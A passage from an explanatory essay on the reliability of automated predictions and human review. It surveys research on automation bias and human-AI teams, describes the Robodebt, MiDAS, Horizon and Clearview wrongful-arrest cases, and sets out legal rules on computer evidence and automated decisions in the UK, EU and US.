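Crystal packing can bend a protein, which could explain some of the mismatch. To allow for this, Terwilliger and colleagues looked at proteins that had been crystallised in two different ways. The two experimental structures typically differed by 0.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), while AlphaFold's predictions differed from the experimental structures by 1.0. Packing therefore seems to explain only part of the mismatch. The version of AlphaFold they tested also did not account for other molecules attached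 to a protein, which a newer version, AlphaFold 3, can include.

A drug designer can expect most of a structure predicted with very high confidence to be accurate. But if her molecule has to fit into one small pocket, she can't tell from the score whether that pocket is among the tenth with substantial errors. She can start work with the prediction, but she needs an experiment on that protein before she relies on the pocket's exact shape.

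## Whether human review improves automated decisions

An office that doubts a prediction about a person usually asks a member of staff to review the case, rather than running an experiment as a drug designer can. Chow's rule for passing uncertain cases to a person assumes that the reviewer gets them right. Anyone who thinks an output needs a human justification likewise assumes that somebody can supply one. Psychologists began comparing experts with simple formulas long before machine learning was common, and the experts seldom did better.

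### Experts against formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would get good grades or a parolee would reoffend. The studies compared experts' own judgments with predictions calculated by putting facts about the person into a formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview.

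Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. A caseworker is in the same position if she has seen a payslip that is missing from the fraud model's data. But she may also treat much weaker evidence, such as a claimant's nervousness on the phone, as sufficient reason to overrule the model.

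Bail decisions are harder to study because courts, like lenders, never see how the people they turn down would have behaved. Released and detained defendants may also differ in ways that the records don't show. For example, if judges detain people who behave threateningly in court, the detained defendants will be more dangerous than released defendants with the same record, and an algorithm trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the detained ones.

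Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around this in 2018, using records from New York City. Cases reach judges there more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. If an algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, researchers can compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the strict judge's 80, because they know what happened to everyone in both groups. They estimated that stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in misconduct by detaining only 48.2% as many extra people, if they had detained the riskiest first. Judges also released 48.5% of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

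The algorithm therefore seems to pick out risky defendants better than these judges did. But it might still make mistakes that a judge could correct, so researchers also need to test the two together.

### People and programs together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

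The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the combination seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.19), though there were too few results to rule out chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

It mattered even more who was better at the task to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, combining them gave a gain (g = 0.46), and when the AI alone beat the people, it gave a loss (g = −0.54). One experiment gave people help from an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

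| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting the AI's mistakes. If so, reviewers help most where they could already do better than the program, and an office that bought the program because its staff were making too many mistakes should expect less from their review. Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two is better alone is a little unfair to the combination, since an office has to test both to know which is better.

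Most of those experiments used older classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. By 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors. But the results match the earlier pattern, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

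How people and AI divide the work may affect accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4 diagnose the same written cases. The program then set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the program's analysis before giving their own and 82% when they gave theirs first, against 75% with conventional resources. The program alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. In an earlier trial with the same cases, some of these researchers had found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot.

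### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, leads to the first error. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was right and between 20% and 45% when it was wrong. Experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better but still usually followed them.

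Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the score on each by about 28 points on average.

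Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. The other group had correct advice on the same three cases, and no group worked without AI, so some physicians may have scored lower because they lacked good advice, even if they didn't believe the bad advice.

Better software may make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

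*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear recent example of people rejecting good advice. In the trial, 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, read difficult written cases and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. One group worked alone, while the other answered, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise. The lists included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases for physicians working alone, 57.5% for those who saw the suggestions, and 77.1% for GPT-5 by itself.

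On 178 occasions a physician began with a wrong answer and then saw a right one from GPT-5. The physician corrected the answer 85 times and kept the mistake 93 times. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. (The 69 seem to be all the group's answers that were right at first. Many of them would have come with right suggestions, so the trial provides little evidence about how well physicians resist wrong ones.)

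*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites studies in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and others in which people still preferred its advice. Warning the welfare office's staff about automation bias might lead them to overrule more of the model's mistakes but also more of its correct outputs, so the warning improves their decisions only if they can tell which outputs are wrong.

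Members of the public find it hard to judge a language model's medical suggestions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Three language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, less often than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Many told the model too little about the symptoms. They were also poor at choosing among its suggestions. Of those suggestions, 34.0% were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people finally listed, so their own judgement added very little. All three models are now old, and newer ones might ask better questions.

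### What explanations do to reviewers

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people see when an AI's answer rests on a bad reason. People classified two sets of reviews as positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each had something to add. Working together improved accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

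Explanations can raise a reviewer's average accuracy and still make her worse at catching errors. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 60 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other eight wrong answers, so she is right on 60 + 8 = 68 questions. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so she is right on 72 + 2 = 74. Her score rises by six points, but she catches only two of the program's 20 errors instead of eight.

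This may explain why the two meta-analyses differ. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will produce such an improvement. The 2026 result also comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. An office can test whether explanations help its reviewers reject wrong flags by counting how many wrong flags they reject with and without explanations.

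### Stating uncertainty

In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people read language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their confidence was higher than the models' own, which the researchers measured from token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, people's estimates came closer to how often the answers were right, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

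Small differences in how an AI tool expresses uncertainty can affect whether people accept its answers. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, about 400 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

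Showing reviewers how accurate the AI is may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

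The ratings came from three other language models and did not express ChatGPT's own uncertainty, so the physicians were in effect getting further opinions. Other models may also spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one ChatGPT made on its own, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. Because the physicians saw both the test result and the traffic light, the trial can't show which helped.

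In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying a program's confidence made no significant difference on average. Some displays seem to work and others don't, so an office would have to test its own.

A recommendation can influence people separately from the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this may be because a judge who releases a defendant without a recommendation takes all the blame if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who followed one can point to it. Similarly, a caseworker who clears a flagged claim may worry about having to explain her decision later, even if she knows that most flags are wrong.

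### What good reviewers do differently

The most detailed evidence on overruling algorithms comes from bail judges in a large east-coast American city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same number of people. Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

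These successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent offence while on release.

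A reviewer therefore needs relevant information that the program lacks. If she looks only at what the program has already used, she may count it twice. Suppose the woman's irregular income is six times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones, and the model has already fully accounted for this. After the flag, the odds of fraud are 18 to 99, a probability of 15.4%. A caseworker who treats the irregular income as separate evidence will multiply the odds by six again, which gives 108 to 99, or 52%, when the correct figure is still 15.4%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, when people and AI share enough of their information, it is better to let one of them decide alone than to have the person decide with the AI's help.

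A program's output can also depend on the human's judgment. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the program was supposed to analyse each case independently, even when the clinician had given her diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 transcripts, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them beforehand, but in only 3% of those where it had not. A clinician who took this agreement as confirmation would have been relying partly on her own opinion.

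Reviewers also need the authority to overrule. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a county's child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had shown staff wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records to go on. But the bail judges had full authority and most of them used it badly, so authority helps only reviewers who have good grounds for overruling.

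The effect of review time is less clear because these studies did not vary it. Clinicians in Everett's trial spent about eleven minutes on each case. At that pace, one caseworker would need about 107 hours to review the welfare office's 585 flags, and longer if she had to ask for payslips. If the office allows her one minute per flag, her review will probably be less effective than the reviews in these trials.

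Feedback helps people correct a tendency to overestimate or underestimate how often something happens. Yale Scientific describes an experiment in which people predicted who would reoffend. Those who found out after each prediction whether they were right learned that violent reoffending was rarer than they had thought and adjusted, while those who got no feedback kept overestimating it. Judges are like the second group, because they may wait two years to learn what a defendant did, or never find out.

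Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a contested election. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before.

### Checking a decision and hearing a person

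Nearly all of these studies test whether review makes decisions more accurate. An office may also offer review so that the person affected can give her side. Vredenburgh thinks people have an interest in doing so, whatever the effect on the error rate. If reviewers make a good model's decisions slightly worse on average, that is a reason not to have them reconsider every case from the file, but a much weaker reason to refuse to listen to someone who says her file is wrong. The patients in the trials existed only on paper and could not add anything.

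A hearing can also give the reviewer independent information, which reviewers in many experiments lacked. When the woman with two part-time jobs sends in her payslips, the caseworker no longer has to rely on a hunch to overrule the flag. The payslips help only if the caseworker is free to change the result.

People who appeal are also likely to differ from other flagged people. Suppose 40% of the honest claimants appeal but only 10% of the fraudulent ones do, because most fraudulent claimants expect a closer look to expose them. The office then receives 198 honest appeals and nine fraudulent ones, so 96% of the appeals are justified, although only 85% of the flags are wrong. The other 297 honest claimants do not appeal, perhaps because they are ill, afraid of the office or unaware of the flag, so the office would still have to check uncontested flags.

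## What happens when outputs are recorded as facts, and what the law requires

When a flagged claimant doesn't reply, an office can investigate the flag or treat her silence as an admission. Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan programmed their software to treat silence as an admission, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Their programs followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The British Post Office also relied on accounting software without machine learning while courts convicted more than 900 people who ran its branches. In 2025, police in North Dakota had a Tennessee woman arrested partly because of machine learning, but people also made some of the worst mistakes in her case.

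### Australia's averaged incomes

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. Employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. A scheme later known as Robodebt, which the government tried out in 2015 and expanded in 2016, compared the two sets of figures. If they differed and the recipient supplied no better evidence, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the recipient's actual earnings in each one.

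Suppose a woman has no work for half the year and claims a benefit, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half and claims nothing. She has done nothing wrong. But her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the software decides that she earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she now appears to owe

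13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850

The average is a good estimate for someone on a steady wage but a bad one for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits.

Lawyers inside the government warned in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, according to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). From 2017, a tribunal set aside individual debts for this reason. An appeal would have put the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

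When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Nobody can give a proper error rate for Robodebt, because some recipients probably did owe money and an average could not show which ones, or how much.

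### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, including a question about whether she had meant to mislead the agency. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the program recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

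Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of it. An employer may have entered the wrong week, or the claimant may have misread a form. Someone who never saw the questionnaire has given no evidence about her intentions.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The *Detroit Free Press* reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 findings the program made by itself were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. In total, about 44,000 of 62,784 findings were wrong. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but still high, and it may have been lower because staff improved the results or because they handled clearer cases.

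About 15% of the fully automatic findings were correct, almost the same precision as the invented welfare office's model. That precision can justify an inquiry, but MiDAS issued findings and penalties without one. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

### The Post Office's missing money

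Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of Post Office branches from 1999. It recorded transactions and calculated, rather than estimated, how much cash a branch should hold, but bugs sometimes made the total wrong. When the till held less than this total, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money and held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for it. It often went on to allege theft or false accounting.

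In December 2019 the High Court found that early versions of Horizon were not remotely robust, and Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters proving that Horizon was to blame. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. A police investigation continues.

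Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Tamper-evident records would have exposed these changes, but not the bugs.

### A face on a fake ID

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had taken money from several banks. In neighbouring West Fargo, police with a similar case ran the photo on a suspect's fake identity card through Clearview AI, a face-recognition program that searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. It returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos of the person using the card to Clearview.

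That assumption mattered more than the program's accuracy. Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that someone who uses a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match would have identified only the person on the card. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to Lipps's complaint, she differed from the woman in the footage in build, facial features and tattoos.

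Searching so many pictures also makes false matches likely. If a program wrongly matches a given face with only one picture in ten million, it will still find about 300 false matches in a database of three billion. The best match may be a stranger a thousand miles away, so police need other evidence connecting that person to the crime.

A judge signed a warrant for Lipps on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested her on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail in Tennessee and about two in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Tennessee also held her over alleged probation violations, so the match may not explain all of her time in jail there. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Fargo's detective did not learn until 5 December that she was in custody in North Dakota, according to the police account in Fox News' *Facial recognition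 error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*. The prosecutor, the detective and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, and the jail released her the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* counts her as at least the ninth American to suffer this kind of mistake.

The dismissal allows prosecutors to bring the charges again. One of her lawyers said the authorities had refused to state that she had no part in the frauds (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is in a similar position to a claimant whose flag stays in the file after her payslips arrive.

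Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The defendants deny that the detective relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification, but they admit that Fargo's police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city wants the court to dismiss the suit permanently, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December. No court has yet decided which account is right. A prosecutor and a judge both found enough evidence for the warrant, as Fargo's current police chief has pointed out, but they presumably relied on what the detective told them, so their approval may have added little independent checking.

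### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so by default they treat its output much like a fact. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out this presumption in a call for evidence on whether to change it. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working, according to the Expert Witness Institute.

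The rule used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who used a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended scrapping this requirement. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from the following year, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

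There is a serious practical case for the presumption. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that computer evidence appears in cases ranging from complex fraud trials to large numbers of driving cases. If prosecutors had to call a witness to vouch for every breath-test machine, phone and shop till, trials would slow down, mostly to establish things nobody disputes. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry raised this concern about speed.

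Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* criticises the presumption because a defendant needs evidence to rebut it, and that evidence is usually inside the system. Subpostmasters could see that their accounts didn't balance, but Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. The less access a defendant had to such evidence, the harder the presumption was to rebut.

Even a presumption that is nearly always correct can mislead a court about a particular kind of record. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, which makes 120,000 accounts a year, and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one account in a thousand. If 60 subpostmasters a year steal money, there will be 120 false shortfalls and 60 true ones. The software is right 99.9% of the time, yet two out of three shortfalls are false. Prosecutors bring only the accounts that show a shortfall, so a court that asked only whether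 the computer generally worked would miss how often those shortfalls are false.

The presumption is even less suited to machine learning. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that computer scientists do not accept that all software is reliable. But a model can also return a false output while working exactly as its developers intended, so a court could accept that it was "operating correctly" and still not know how often it is wrong. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are uncertain by design.

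Reform has moved slowly. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. It proposed to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI, and to leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records. Horizon shows how hard that line may be to draw, since it both recorded transactions and calculated the shortfalls. In February 2026, peers considered an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought section 69 back, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March they debated another version. As Parallel Parliament records, it would have let a court admit computer evidence that

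- nobody challenges,
- nobody could reasonably challenge, or
- the court is reasonably satisfied is reliable.

Defendants would have had to be given a reasonable opportunity to challenge the output. This seems a better answer to the practical objection than restoring section 69. Most breath tests and till receipts would go unchallenged, and prosecutors would have to prove reliability only where someone had raised a real dispute. The court would treat the output as evidence to test instead of presuming it to be fact.

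The presumption was still in force during the March debate, and no repeal appears to have followed. In that debate, Lord Beamish called the presumption an "absurdity" and asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of criminal and civil procedure. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has hinted at change, according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The government that issued the call for evidence left office in 2026.

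### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person is still entitled to have a human intervene, to give their own side and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

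Article 22 is not limited to AI, so it would cover a program like MiDAS, which recorded fraud and imposed penalties by fixed rules. But because it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender can buy a credit score from an agency, have an employee enter the decision, and argue that a human made it. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant could get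 an explanation from neither company, since the agency would deny having made a decision and the bank would usually not know how the score was calculated.

Under SCHUFA, the law can treat a probability as a decision that the agency has to answer for, even though statistics separates estimating a probability from deciding what to do about it. The court found that when one company makes the estimate and another makes the decision, the estimate may settle the outcome.

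The ruling awkwardly makes an agency's duty depend on how its customers use its score. The same score could count as a decision if one bank follows it automatically, but as mere information if another weighs it against other evidence, and the agency may not know which its customers do. Courts must also determine how much weight employees really give a score. That will be hard if the employees themselves don't know, and research on automation bias suggests they often won't. Still, a test based only on whether a person signed the form would be much easier to evade.

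The same question could arise in a welfare office. Article 22 plainly matters if a flag automatically stops a claimant's payments, but if the flag only prompts a caseworker to phone, the effect on the claimant may not be significant enough for the article to apply.

### How much the agency has to explain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people can demand, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated check rated her credit too low. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what this meant.

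The court held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

If the welfare office used the two-input network described earlier, the score of the woman with two part-time jobs would be 0.36 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.71, where 0.9 stands for how much her pay varies and 0.2 for how long she has held her jobs. Few claimants could use that formula. But the office could also tell her that it would not have flagged her if her pay had varied about half as much. Replacing 0.9 with 0.48 gives a score of 0.50, and the office flags only scores above 0.50. She would then know that her payslips matter,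 but not why varying pay should count against her, because the court required an explanation, in Henin and Le Métayer's sense, and not a justification of the rule.

The court also held that trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right to an explanation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal its secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides whether the applicant may see it. The court now reads the GDPR as requiring reasons for an automated output when the automated processing itself decided the person's case.

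### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for what it calls high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, although the trials with trained physicians suggest awareness may not protect them much.

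It has a special rule for programs that identify people by their faces at a distance. At least two people with the necessary training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for police or border work. Two careful reviewers might not have saved Lipps. Shown her picture beside the one on the fake ID, both could have agreed that the faces looked alike. The detectives' mistake was about whose photo the program had searched for, and a reviewer would have had to ask where it came from. (The Act also bans programs that build face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, which is how Clearview collected its pictures.)

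Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation decides something important about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The organisation must explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, this applies even if a person made the final decision.

Neither right is fully in effect yet. The EU amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 applies from the same dates.

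It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter, which was generally due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. It may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, someone refused a loan will have to rely mostly on the GDPR.

The Act would also miss much of the damage in these cases, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging, Horizon's accounts or, on the available descriptions, MiDAS's fixed rules. A government could avoid the Act by replacing a well-tested model with a crude formula, which might leave claimants worse off. The GDPR's wider wording is an advantage here. It does not cover police investigations, but a separate EU directive does,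 with a similar limit on solely automated decisions.

### The proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American federal courts admit an expert's opinion only if it helps the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A computer's output can face an easier test if no expert presents it. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering an AI-generated estimate of damages without an expert usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic.

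The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The rule would not apply to simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

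Much would depend on what the party wanted the output to prove. If the welfare office offered a flag as proof that a claimant had committed fraud, a judge could reject it because most flags are wrong. The model's test results might be good enough if the office only wanted to show that her claim deserved an inquiry. At a reliability hearing, the office would at least have to disclose the 15.4% figure.

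The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objects that the rule's term "machine-generated", taken literally, includes any computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worries that courts would start demanding proof for location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely. Other critics fear that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they would need. But a poor defendant may also be unable to afford an expert to challenge a machine's output when nobody has had to show that it is reliable.

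The rule is not in force. The committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to the agenda for its spring 2026 meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away. In June the committee above the drafting committee sent the proposal back for further study.

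Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the proposal.

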